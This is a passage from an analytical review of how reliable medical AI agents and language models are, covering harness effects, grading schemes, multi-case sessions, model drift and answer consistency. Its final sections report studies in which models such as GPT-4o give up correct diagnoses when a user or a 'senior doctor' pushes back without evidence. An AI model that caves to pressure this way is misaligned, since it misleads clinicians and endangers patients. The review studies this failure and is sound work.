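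The finding only partly supports the set-up view. How people combine models can change accuracy by ten points, but an arrangement that looks sensible can lower it. Across all the systems, teams of agents were more accurate than single models in only 53% of the comparisons.

### How much depends on the harness

A fairer test of the set-up view keeps the model fixed and changes only the software around it. *MedHarnessBench* (Tang and Wang, 2026) did this with eight models on three benchmarks, including PhysicianBench. Its harness helps the agent gather evidence, tracks unfinished work, and checks that an order has reached the record. It raised pass@3 in 19 of 24 comparisons.

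With the new harness, GPT-5.5's pass@3 on PhysicianBench rose from 38% to 45%. Kimi K2.7 Code gained the most, from 2% to 15%, while Qwen3.7-Max slipped from 20% to 19%. Even with three attempts, the best model solved fewer than half the tasks. GPT-5.5 gained 41 points on a sample of 20 tasks but 7 points on all 100, so small samples can greatly overstate a harness's benefit.

Tang and Wang's baseline pass@3 of 38% for GPT-5.5 is 19 points lower than the 57.4% that Liu and colleagues had measured on the same tasks with the same formula. This difference is larger than the gain from Tang and Wang's harness. It could come from the settings, the software or the grading model, but anyone comparing PhysicianBench scores across papers should expect differences of this size.

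Other studies also find that the harness affects results, but usually less than the model does. *MedicalHarness* (2026) attributes about a quarter of the variation in results to the harness and to how well it suits the model. The model explained the largest share, and no harness was best for every model and task. In χ-Bench, Kimi K2.6 completed 3% of tasks with one harness and 16% with another.

A harness may help an agent finish its work more than it improves the agent's judgement. In *Asclepius*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents run a simulated emergency department for a whole shift. The agents drifted from their instructions, left treatments incomplete, and treated patients more or less promptly depending on severity. The team built a harness that rewrites its own operating manual between shifts, offers a library of treatment instructions and divides the patients' care among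 three sub-agents. On new sets of patients, it raised the correctness of critical actions by 22%, while diagnostic accuracy stayed about the same. This fits the errors in PhysicianBench, where agents often identified what to order but didn't order it.

### Does all-or-nothing grading exaggerate failure?

All-or-nothing grading gives an agent that forgets a backup plan the same zero as one that prescribes the wrong drug. In Tang and Wang's tests on PhysicianBench, GPT-5.5 passed 80% of the checkpoints, but its pass@3 on whole tasks was only 38%. The same agent can seem like a competent junior doctor or unusable, depending on which score is reported.

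*BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on a patient's behalf, shows how much the choice of score matters for newer models. Each model made three attempts at each of 47 scenarios. Claude Opus 5 met the strict standard in 52% of its attempts and reached a complete outcome in 82%. Grok 4.6 met the strict standard in exactly as many attempts but reached a complete outcome in only 66%.

Grading errors also build up over checkpoints, as they do over repeated runs. If a grader wrongly fails 3% of correct checkpoints, an agent that does perfect work will still be marked as failing about one in five tasks with seven checkpoints. In χ-Bench, a healthcare worker who reviewed nine attempts disagreed with the grading model on 3 of 69 judgements. When a different model, GLM-5.2, regraded three of the combinations, Claude Opus 4.6's top score fell from 28.0% to 21.8%, losing most of its lead over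 GPT-5.5, which stayed at 20.9%. The original grader was also a Claude model, so a bias toward answers like its own may have raised Opus's score.

The most important gap is that neither PhysicianBench nor χ-Bench reports how often qualified people, working at their normal pace, would pass every check. A specialist answering a colleague's question might well leave out the backup plan too. Until someone measures this, a score of 46% shows that agents miss things physicians consider necessary, but not that they miss more than physicians do. Supporters of the trials view could reasonably ask for that comparison before accepting these benchmarks as evidence against it.

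Still, the strict score is the right one for some purposes. If an agent writes the correct prescription in a note but never places the order, the patient doesn't get the drug, however many other checkpoints the agent passed. An agent that passes 80% of the checkpoints, with seven per task, misses one or two on average. The doctor has to check all seven to find them, so more than a fifth of the work may remain. An agent working without supervision would need a high strict score, but one that drafts a plan for a doctor to complete could be useful with a much lower score if its omissions are easy to spot.

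A better scheme would weight each failure by the harm it could do, so that a dangerous dose counted for more than a missing follow-up date. Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026) argue in *How to benchmark medical AI agents* that benchmarks should assess the reasoning, the safety of the process and the use of resources as well as the final output. Such a benchmark would penalise an agent that reached the right result by pressuring a patient.

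Replacing the strict score with the checkpoint average would also lose information. In Tang and Wang's baseline runs on PhysicianBench, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 both passed 78% of the checkpoints. But GPT-5.4's pass@3 was 33% and Claude Sonnet 5's was 17%, presumably because Claude Sonnet 5's misses were spread over more tasks. A hospital that looked only at the average would think the two models equally good, although Claude Sonnet 5 would finish far fewer tasks for its doctors.

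## Does accuracy fall when many cases share one session?

In most of the tests so far, the model started each case with nothing else in its context window. A hospital could do the same, or it could give one agent a whole morning's cases in a single session. A heavy workload affects these two arrangements very differently.

When software starts a new session for each case, the model receives only its instructions and that case. Answering a case doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so nothing carries over and case 10,000 is handled the same way as case 1, apart from random variation. This stops being true if the provider updates the model, someone changes the settings or instructions, or the product saves notes from earlier conversations and adds them to new ones.

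In a shared session, the text of earlier cases stays in the model's context, so by the fortieth patient it is also reading about 39 others. Besides the ordinary effects of length, the model may attribute one patient's allergy or laboratory value to another, a risk that a long record of a single patient doesn't create.

Sharing also multiplies the reading. Suppose each of *N* cases adds *t* tokens, and the model rereads the whole session each time it handles a new case. In total it reads

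$$t\,(1+2+\dots+N)=\frac{t\,N(N+1)}{2}$$

tokens, compared with *tN* for separate calls. Going from 5 cases to 80 increases the total 16-fold with separate calls and 216-fold in a shared session.

### Eighty small tasks at once

Klang and colleagues compared two ways of handling batches of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 tasks. Each batch mixed three kinds of task: finding an abstract among 234,650 PubMed records on cancer, extracting a field from a discharge note, and calculating a dose. In one arrangement, a single agent received the whole batch and could use every tool. In the other, an orchestrator passed each task to a separate worker with one tool, then merged the replies. A program marked an answer correct only if it matched the key exactly, ignoring capitalization and spaces.

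The team ran ten batches of each size with each of four models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, Llama 2 70B and Qwen3 8B.

| | 5 tasks | 80 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All four models, one agent | 73.1% | 16.6% |
| All four models, a worker per task | 90.6% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, one agent | 96% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, a worker per task | 96% | 91.4% |

The clearest comparison is for GPT-4.1-mini. With five tasks, it was as accurate in one shared session as with separate workers, but with 80 tasks its accuracy was 57 percentage points lower in the shared session. The small decline with separate workers could be chance, because the 96% accuracy at five tasks is based on only 50 tasks (ten batches of five) and has a Wilson interval of about 86% to 99%.

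The token counts roughly follow the formula. With separate workers, GPT-4.1-mini's total rose 16-fold, from 3,700 tokens for five tasks to 60,000 for 80. With a single agent it rose about 156-fold, from 25,000 to 3.9 million. The single agent took a third as long as the workers on five tasks but almost three times as long on 80. (The paper gives these times in seconds, which would mean more than four days for one batch, so the units are probably wrong and only the ratios are useful.)

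The pooled figure of 16.6% probably overstates how badly a single agent answers. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and has a window of 4,096 tokens, which a couple of long discharge notes can fill. Many of the large single-agent batches for Llama 2 and Qwen3 8B failed early and returned no valid output. If the team scored those batches as zero, the average mixes wrong answers with missing ones. The required format may have added to the failures, since the single agent had to return all 80 answers in one structured file and a formatting error could lose them all. The 62-point fall for GPT-4.1-mini is better evidence, though that model is also small and dates from early 2025.

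The experiment also changed two things at once. Each worker had a fresh session and only one tool, while the single agent had to choose among several. Giving every task a fresh session with all the tools would separate the two effects. The team did not compare mixed batches with batches of one kind of task, so the results don't show how much the mixture matters. None of the tasks required a diagnosis or a treatment decision.

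With separate workers, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 65.3%, even though each worker saw only one task and should not have been affected by how many others were waiting. Only the orchestrator handled the whole batch, and it may have misrouted tasks or lost answers while merging them. If so, an ordinary program that sends out the tasks one by one and stores the replies might prevent most of the decline, but Klang and colleagues did not test this.

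Mount Sinai, the hospital system where the team worked, says in *Orchestrated Multi-Agent AI Systems Outperforms Single Agents in Health Care* (2026) that performance under load "depends less on the AI itself and more on how it's designed". The data support only part of this, because the choice of model still mattered a great deal. If the pooled figures weight the four models equally, GPT-4.1-mini outscored the average of the other three by about 35 points on 80 tasks, even when every task had its own worker.

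### When grouping questions works

The same group seemed to recommend the opposite in an earlier study, *A strategy for cost-effective large language model use at health system-scale* (Klang, Apakama and colleagues, 2024). They put many questions about real patients' notes into a single prompt and ran more than 300,000 experiments with ten models. Accuracy fell as the questions and notes increased, but the two strongest models, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, could handle up to 50 tasks together once the team had dealt with avoidable failures. Grouping 50 tasks cut the cost by up to 17-fold.

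One would expect a saving of this size when questions share a source, because a grouped prompt sends the note once instead of 50 times. If the note is 25 times as long as each question, 50 separate calls use 50 × 26 = 1,300 units of text, about 17 times the 25 + 50 = 75 units in a grouped prompt.

The agent study lacked this advantage because its tasks were unrelated and tool results could accumulate in the session. It also used different models, some of them weaker. The two results are therefore compatible. It is reasonable to put 15 questions about one patient's notes in a single prompt, but that doesn't justify putting 15 patients in one agent's session.

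According to Mount Sinai's *Study Identifies Strategy for AI Cost-Efficiency in Health Care Settings*, the performance of even advanced models such as GPT-4 sometimes dropped suddenly and unpredictably under heavy load, which the 2024 averages do not show. A hospital that tested grouped prompts on only a few batches could easily miss these drops.

### Twenty-five insurance cases in one session

χ-Bench answers two objections to the 2026 study, because it used much stronger models and its insurance and care-management tasks require judgement. For its "marathon" runs, the team loaded all 25 tasks of one kind into the simulator and told the agent to finish them in any order. Each agent did this three times for each kind of work. The table compares the percentage of tasks passed with the same agent's results when every task had its own session.

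| Agent | Work | Separate sessions | One session |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | Requesting approval | 29.3 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | Reviewing requests | 32.0 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | Care management | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | Requesting approval | 24.0 | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | Reviewing requests | 17.3 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | Care management | 32.0 | 2.7 |

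The average falls from about 22.7% to 3.8% when many cases share one session. A full context window doesn't explain the drop. GPT-5.5 ran out of room, and its software had to compress the session four to six times while requesting approvals. But Claude Opus 4.7, which had a window of a million tokens and never needed compression, completed a similar number of cases.

The agents failed mainly by leaving cases unfinished. In the sessions the team inspected, a median of 21 cases were open at once. The agents moved from case to case, saved partial work and rarely took the last step. Neither agent submitted any requests for approval, so the 8% that passed presumably came from the five cases that called for gathering more evidence first. On the other two kinds of work, the agents reached a final decision or care plan in only 3 to 8 of the 25 cases per session.

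Unfinished cases may not explain the whole drop. Over its three review sessions, GPT-5.5 finalised at least nine cases and passed two, a pass rate of at most 22%. In separate sessions, it passed 32% of all its attempts. The sample is too small to show that it did worse on the cases it finished, but there is no sign that it did well on them.

The same agents did about six times as well when each case had its own session, which is good evidence for the set-up view. The team could have tried a simpler fix first, such as telling the agent to close each case before opening the next. Even with separate sessions, the agents failed more than three quarters of the tasks, so crowding is only one of their problems.

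### Newer models and long lists

No comparable medical study covers a wide range of newer models, but a non-medical one does. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested 16 models on lists of 2 to 2,000 short items, asking for a total such as the number of positive film reviews. It used only items that every model had got right when given them one at a time. GPT-5 had the highest average success rate, 81.8%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 80.3%. Success rates for all the models fell slowly up to about 100 items and noticeably above 200. At 2,000 items, no model got more than 20% of the totals right.

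The scoring would produce what the authors call a collapse even if each item were as easy as before. A total is right only if every item is right or the errors cancel, so the chance of a wrong total grows with the number of items, as it does with the number of steps in a long task. A model with 99.9% accuracy per item would get the total right 37% of the time for 1,000 items and 14% of the time for 2,000.

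To see what had gone wrong, the team had the cheaper models write out an answer for every item. In runs with at least one error, Gemini 2.5 Flash got an average of 5.5 items wrong, which fits the simple calculation. Grok 4 Fast averaged 117, so its accuracy on individual items must have fallen sharply in those runs. At 2,000 items, the program also couldn't read nearly 30% of all outputs because they were so badly formatted.

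The number of items mattered more than the amount of text. Padding each item with irrelevant sentences raised the average length from 136 to 326 tokens but hardly changed success rates. However, the padding was the same few sentences about grass and sky, which are much easier to tell apart from a film review than one patient's blood results are from another's.

Models left out some of the items in 171 of 4,620 runs, and only 27 of those outputs included a suggestion that the user split the list. A hospital that wants to know how many of 1,000 discharge notes mention a fall should therefore use software that calls the model once per note and adds up the answers.

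### Earlier questions in an ordinary chat

Doctors may also ask a chatbot several questions in the same conversation. Prosperi, Rancati and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency in causal reasoning for large language models*, put 60 yes-or-no questions about HIV drugs to several older models, both as separate calls and in a chat that kept all the earlier prompts. Llama 3.3 70B's answers agreed almost perfectly across repeated separate calls (kappa 0.96), but agreement between its answers in separate calls and in the chat averaged only 0.63.

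The study can't show whether the answers from the chat or from the separate calls were better. Scored against the reference answers, Llama 3.3 did better in the chat, Mistral 7B did slightly worse and Mixtral did about the same. But GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had written those reference answers, and six human experts gave the scenarios and answers an average of only 3.4 out of 5. The chat platform may also have differed from the separate calls in ways other than its memory.

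### When the model changes between cases

Starting a fresh session does not protect against changes in the model. *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge* (2026) uses the term "service drift" for changes in a model's behaviour that follow unannounced updates by its provider. This drift does not depend on how many cases a hospital has run, but staff could mistake it for an effect of volume because both appear over time.

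Versions of a model that share a name can differ in accuracy. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, cites a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023 versions. The *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* (2025) found different medical scores for the July and October 2024 releases of Claude 3.5.

There is less clinical evidence for drift. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, built a specialised model that extracts events such as deaths and hospital stays from telephone interviews in a heart-disease trial. In tests, it was more robust to drift over time than different versions of GPT-4, which suggests that GPT-4's results changed more from version to version. In *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid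 nodules* (2026), chatbots answered the same 12 scenarios in April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four, sometimes closer to the guidelines and sometimes further away. Some of these changes may be random variation. If a chatbot changed one answer in five between two runs on the same day, we would expect two or three changes in 12 scenarios even without an update.

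A hospital can avoid silent updates by running a downloaded model on its own computers or by requesting a dated version from the provider. But old versions don't stay available forever. Prosperi's team had to replace Mixtral in one experiment because their university's computing cluster no longer offered it.

Public chat products give even less control. Harada (2026), in *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models*, found that ChatGPT's interface showed only the product name, not the exact version. Harada proposes that hospitals rerun a fixed set of questions after each update, much as laboratories run control samples. In the published trial, which took place on a single day, ChatGPT compared the hardness of things like steel, marshmallow and justice. The trial shows that such a panel is easy to run, but not that it detects drift in medical answers.

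A panel of real cases would have to be fairly large. Suppose that after an update, *b* cases that used to be right are wrong and *c* cases that used to be wrong are right. A simple test of whether accuracy has changed is

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

where a value above about 2 or below about −2 is unlikely to be chance. In a panel of 500 cases, 40 new errors and 15 new successes amount to a fall of 5 points and give *z* = 3.4. With the same proportions in a panel of 50 cases, *z* would be only about 1.1, and the hospital could not tell the fall from luck. The panel would also reveal changes that cancel out in the average, but only if the hospital knows how many answers change when it runs the same version twice.

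## Does the same case get the same answer?

To measure how often a model's answers change when the model hasn't been updated, a hospital can repeat a case word for word, change its form but not its medical content, or challenge the answer in a follow-up message. A model that gives consistent answers on one of these tests may not do so on another.

### Why identical questions get different answers

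Most of the variation comes from the random choice of tokens. A model gives each possible next token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here *T* is the temperature. Suppose there are only two possible tokens and one scores a point higher than the other. The software picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 81% at 0.7 and 97% at 0.3. A different token early in a reply can lead to a different diagnosis, because the model builds on what it has already written.

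Even at a temperature of zero, when the software always takes the highest-scoring token, the same case sometimes gets a different reply. Computers round numbers as they add them, so a total depends slightly on the order of the additions, and a server may use a different order when it is handling other users' requests at the same time. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher.

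Even a little randomness changes some answers. To test how models respond to pressure, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, chose 800 questions that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had all answered correctly at a temperature of zero. When they asked the same questions at a temperature of 0.2, the models got 2%, 3% and 6% of them wrong.

### Ten answers to each question

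In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked small models each of the 1,273 MedQA test questions ten times. They ran the models themselves, partly because a commercial service may store its replies and reuse them when a question is repeated. They called an answer consistent if the model chose the same option at least nine times out of ten. The table shows results for two of the medical models, as percentages of the questions.

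| Model | Temperature | Average accuracy | Consistent | Consistently right | Consistently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 71.7 | 88 | 66 | 23 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 0.7 | 70.1 | 60 | 47 | 13 |
| BioMistral-7B | 0.3 | 37.1 | 75 | 25 | 49 |
| BioMistral-7B | 0.7 | 32.9 | 34 | 7 | 27 |

Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered Bio-Medical-Llama's accuracy by less than 2 points but its consistency by 28 points. Its average accuracy also barely changed between runs, because about as many answers changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right. A developer who repeated the test and compared only the averages would conclude that the model was stable.

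At the lower temperature, BioMistral gave consistent answers to three quarters of the questions, but about two thirds of those answers were incorrect.

Taking a vote over several runs would remove most of the variation, as the set-up view predicts, but it would do little for accuracy. At a temperature of 0.7, the right option was the most common answer, or tied for it, on about 72% of Bio-Medical-Llama's questions, 2 percentage points above its average accuracy. Accuracy improves more if the model declines the questions it answers inconsistently. It was right on 79% of the questions it answered consistently, but it would have to leave 40% of the test unanswered.

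These small models date from 2024 or earlier, and larger ones are much more consistent. Pinhanez and colleagues tested three larger models on general-knowledge questions, and Llama 3.3 70B answered 98% of them consistently at a temperature of 0.3. It was consistently wrong on 18%, which is nearly all of its errors, so asking a model like this the same question twice would catch almost none of them.

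Long written answers can vary more than a choice between five letters. Wang and colleagues collected ten answers to each of 60 cases from their benchmark, CSEDB, at a temperature of 1. They used worst@k, a measure that counts only the worst of k answers and that OpenAI also used for HealthBench. The best of the six models, MedGPT, lost about a third of its score when only the worst of ten answers counted. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B lost about two thirds. DeepSeek-R1 scored between 0.6 and 0.8 for the worst of up to three answers and about 0.4 for the worst of ten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 0.1 for the worst of ten, but it did badly on nearly every part of the benchmark, so inconsistency is not its main problem.

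Even a low failure rate can produce a loss of a third. At least eight of the benchmark's 30 criteria are pass-or-fail, such as whether the answer avoids a forbidden drug. A model that failed such a criterion in 4% of its answers would pass it ten times in a row only 66% of the time. The ranking needs independent confirmation, because the company that makes MedGPT employs the study's first author. All six models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

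### What three successes in a row reveal

The agent benchmarks ran each task three times, and the results suggest that an agent's chance of success varied from task to task. On χ-Bench, the best agent passed 28.0% of its attempts. If its chance had been 28% on every task, it would have passed all three attempts on 2.2% of the tasks (0.28³), but it did so on 18.7%. On PhysicianBench, GPT-5.5 had a success rate of 46.3%. The same calculation gives 9.9%, but it passed all three attempts on 28% of the tasks.

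The explanation is that the tasks are unequal. Take one task with a 90% chance of success and another with a 10% chance. The average is 50%, and 0.5³ is 12.5%. But the first task succeeds three times in a row 72.9% of the time and the second 0.1% of the time, which averages to 36.5%. In general, if task *t* has a chance *p*ₜ of success,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}p_t^{3}\;\ge\;\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}p_t\right)^{3}$$

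where *N* is the number of tasks. The two sides are equal only if every task has the same chance. The more the tasks differ, the wider the gap.

GPT-5.5's results on the 100 PhysicianBench tasks fit this pattern:

| Successes in three runs | Tasks expected if all had the same chance | Actual tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 38 |
| 1 | 40 | 13 |
| 2 | 35 | 21 |
| 3 | 10 | 28 |

Two thirds of the tasks had the same result in all three attempts. If every task had had the same 46% chance of success, only a quarter would have. The counts imply that a third attempt succeeded about 80% of the time after two successes and about 10% of the time after two failures. Running a failed task again is therefore rarely worthwhile, and few individual tasks had a success rate close to the 46% average.

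Hospitals would benefit from knowing in advance which tasks are reliable and which are hopeless, but the kind of work is not enough to tell them apart. The best χ-Bench agent had a different success rate on each of the three kinds of work. If all tasks of the same kind had the same chance of success, however, the agent would have succeeded three times in a row on only 3.0% of tasks overall, and it actually did so on 18.7%. Most of the variation in the chance of success must therefore be between individual tasks of the same kind.

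Three runs are also too few to show that a model is reliable on any one task. A model with a 70% chance of completing a task will complete it in all three runs about a third of the time, so GPT-5.5 is probably less reliable than it looks on some of the 28 tasks it always completed.

### The same question in a changed form

Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked 100 altered questions and kept the 68 for which the new option was correct. DeepSeek-R1 got 6 fewer of these right than in their original form, o3-mini 11, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 18, Gemini 2.0 Flash 23, GPT-4o 25 and Llama 3.3 70B 26. These models are now well out of date. Even at the time, The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* pointed out that the study did not include GPT-5-Thinking or Gemini 2.5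 Pro.

The change arguably makes the question harder, because the model has to reject every option on the list, including any that are partly right, instead of just finding the best one. The clinician confirmed that the new answer was correct, but not that the question was as easy as before. So the size of the drop is poor evidence about how well a model reasons. The differences between models are better evidence, because all six faced the same altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 lost less than a quarter as many correct answers as GPT-4o.

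*ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, tests the same change along with several others. It puts each question in seven forms: the original, one with no letters on the options, one with Roman numerals, one with the right answer always in fourth place, one that asks for the three wrong options, one with "None of the provided options" as the right answer, and one with no options. GPT-5-mini got between 81% and 91% right on six of the seven forms, but it was right on all seven for only about 60% of the questions. Larger models did better on this measure than small ones, and medical training did not help.

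Several things contribute to that 60%. Asking for three wrong answers is an odd task, and answering without options is a harder one. Some answers would also have changed if the team had asked each question seven times in the same form. Seven identical repeats would be the right baseline, since only changes beyond those seen in the repeats can be due to the form.

Reordering the answer options is a fairer test because it doesn't change the difficulty of the questions. Gu and colleagues did this with 175 *New England Journal of Medicine* questions that require an image. With the image present, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 66% to 71%, and accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-4o stayed level or rose slightly. Only o4-mini's fell, by 3 points. Without the image, reordering did lower accuracy, with GPT-5 dropping from 38% to 32%. A model that is partly guessing is easily swayed by the order, so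 these losses matter less than they would if the model had the image. The averages could still hide individual answers that changed in opposite directions.

The same team also replaced the image in 40 questions with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 81% to 48%, o3's from 77% to 53% and o4-mini's from 72% to 38%. GPT-4o's rose from 37% to 42%. The new image makes each question a different case with the same text, so a model that keeps its first answer is too consistent. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may be harder to read. The original questions are also published, so a model may have learned the answer that goes with the text. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and 40 questions is a small sample.

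### The same numbers in a different format

Hospitals record the same measurement in many ways. "BP 120/70" and "blood pressure 120 over 70", for example, mean the same thing to any doctor. In *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026) wrote out the vital signs of 200 patients from a Boston hospital database in three formats: a structured list, a fixed sentence for each set of readings, and wording copied from real clinical notes. Their benchmark, ClinicNumRobBench, tests whether a model can look up a value, do a calculation, find when a reading was highest or first crossed a limit, and count how often something happened. The table gives accuracy with the structured list and then with the note-style text.

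| Model | Look up | Calculate | Compare | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% → 99% | 97% → 94% | 87% → 72% | 79% → 62% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% → 96% | 97% → 93% | 95% → 83% | 83% → 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% → 96% | 96% → 92% | 94% → 79% | 74% → 62% |
| UltraMedical 8B | 90% → 66% | 67% → 43% | 27% → 19% | 31% → 15% |

The fixed sentences made little difference to most models, so prose in itself is not the problem. With note-style text, all four models in the table lost accuracy on every task. The stronger three had their largest drops on comparing and counting, which require reading the whole series. Even with a clean list, GPT-5 miscounted more than a fifth of the time, so only part of its shortfall comes from the format.

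Two features of the design probably exaggerate the effect. The note-style text was about twice as long as the structured list, and extra length can lower accuracy by itself. The conversion also introduced errors, which the team found in 4 of the 100 converted texts it sampled. If each of those texts was a single set of readings, a history with ten sets would have about a one-in-three chance of containing an error, and an error in any set could change a count.

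A second experiment avoids the problem of length by keeping the fixed sentences and changing one feature at a time. Abbreviations and missing units, both common in hospital notes, caused most of the errors on counting questions, especially in combination. Changes to punctuation or to the order of the readings had almost no effect. A hospital could avoid many of these errors by having ordinary software count and compare readings that are already in structured fields, and using the model just for readings that appear only in the notes.

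### When the user questions the answer

A doctor who doubts an answer will often say so. The model should keep its answer if the doctor gives no new reason and change it if the doctor gives a good one.

Manczak, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, tested five models on the MedQA questions and sent a follow-up message after each answer. Some messages only asked the model to think again. Others said that someone else, such as a senior clinician, favoured a particular wrong answer. A third kind added a passage of four to ten sentences, written by GPT-4.1 to support the most tempting wrong option without stating anything false. All tests used a temperature of zero. The table shows accuracy in percent. The second and third columns are averages over the different messages, and the last column covers only the passages presented as search results.

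| Model | First answer | Asked to rethink | Told of a wrong opinion | Given a misleading "search result" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5 | 92.0 | 89.5 | 47.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.2 | 84.6 | 48.6 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.5 | 89.9 | 87.0 | 32.5 |
| MedGemma 27B | 84.7 | 84.4 | 69.1 | 27.6 |
| MedGemma 4B | 64.2 | 64.1 | 54.2 | 24.4 |

Asking the models to rethink their answers made almost no difference to four of them, so a second message does no harm in itself. Claude Sonnet 4 was the exception, and most of its loss came from one message, which asked it to look for unsupported assumptions in its own reasoning and lowered its accuracy to 69.6%. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 gave almost equally good first answers, but reporting someone else's opinion to them lowered accuracy by 3 points in one and 43 in the other.

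The timing of misleading remarks also matters. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 88.3% when the question itself mentioned a recent similar case with a wrong diagnosis, but 34.0% when a similar remark came after its answer. The remarks were not worded identically, but a test that puts all the misleading material in the first message would have missed most of this weakness.

The misleading passages are harder to judge. They contained medical arguments, and a well-written argument for another diagnosis might make a doctor waver too. Each passage also argued for the option most likely to mislead the model, and an ordinary search would rarely return text so well targeted. Still, a system that searches a long record can easily find true but outdated text, such as the old note about withholding warfarin, and these results suggest that models give such text too much weight.

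MED-STRESS, the test for which Xiao and colleagues chose their 800 questions, pressures the model for three messages without offering new evidence about the patient. In one version, the user simply asks the model to check its answer. In the others, a senior doctor disagrees, the user gives a plausible but false physiological argument, or the user warns that a different answer would be safer. The table shows averages over all four versions. Its last column, the product of the first two, is the share of all questions on which the model was right both at the start and at the end.

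| Model | Right at first | Of those, still right after three messages | Right at both points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.8% | 92.2% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.0% | 86.2% | 83% |
| Qwen3 4B | 82.0% | 80.4% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.4% | 65.1% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.6% | 62.7% | 61% |
| Qwen3 30B | 93.0% | 58.3% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 97.9% | 41.5% | 41% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 8B | 78.8% | 7.2% | 6% |
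| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.3% | 1.6% | 1% |

GPT-4o had the best first answers but abandoned more than half of them under pressure. It dropped 16% of its correct answers when the user only asked it to check, 63% when the user offered a false argument and 96% when a senior doctor disagreed. Qwen3 4B resisted pressure better than the much larger Qwen3 30B, so a larger model was not necessarily more robust. The first-column scores for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are inflated because the team picked questions that these three could answer.

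A simple fix removes much of the weakness, which is consistent with the set-up view. When told to put evidence ahead of agreement, GPT-4o kept 92.8% of its correct answers, up from 41.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 kept 96.6%, up from 62.7%. The instruction did little for Llama 3.1 8B, which kept 8.0%, but extra training on examples of standing firm raised its share to 99.8%.

That training also made the model less likely to correct its mistakes. When the team gave models valid evidence against their wrong answers, the model trained to stand firm corrected only 60% of them. Models trained with two other methods corrected 78% and 98%, but gave way more easily under pressure. A clinic needs a model that keeps right answers under pressure and corrects wrong ones, so a test that rewards only firmness will favour stubborn models. The correction figures cover only the trained models, so it is unclear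 whether the instruction has the same side effect.

GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and most of the other models in these two studies have successors. The contradiction test by Shen and colleagues, from June 2026, covers somewhat more recent models. It is a milder challenge, because the conflicting statement is part of the case and comes from the patient. GPT-5 reversed 27% of its correct judgements, Qwen3-Max 15%, Gemini 3 Pro 10% and DeepSeek 6%. Newer models evidently still differ a good deal, although the samples were small.

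### When stability is misleading

A high stability score can be misleading, according to the same study. One of its seven models was a version of Qwen3 32B that had been compressed to save memory by storing its weights as less precise numbers. It reversed only 5% of its correct judgements when a case contained a contradiction, fewer than any of the four large models. But it was poor at picking out the relevant facts from a rambling account. On an index that rewards complete and precise extraction and penalises long replies, it scored 1.06, compared with 4.98 for GPT-5. Shen and colleagues conclude that its stability was an illusion, because after compression the model understood too little for a contradiction to affect its judgement.

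The data support a somewhat weaker claim. On clean cases, the compressed model judged urgency correctly 39 times out of 40, and it changed only one of those judgements when patients described their symptoms in everyday language. Its 5% on contradictions is consistent with two reversals among 38 correct answers. It was steady and mostly right on both tasks, but bad at a third. A hospital can conclude that stability on one task doesn't indicate skill on another, but BioMistral, not the compressed model, is the example of a model that is steadily wrong.

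Flip rates have a blind spot of this kind, however, because both Shen and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues count reversals only among answers that were right at first. A model that got ten cases right out of 100 and kept all ten would have a perfect score. In the contradiction test, the medically trained version of Qwen3 8B had 28 of 40 cases right at first and reversed 14 of them. Its flip rate of 50% leaves out the 12 cases that it had wrong from the start. It would take only four numbers to report how many cases were right both times, wrong both times, changed from right to wrong, and changed from wrong to right.

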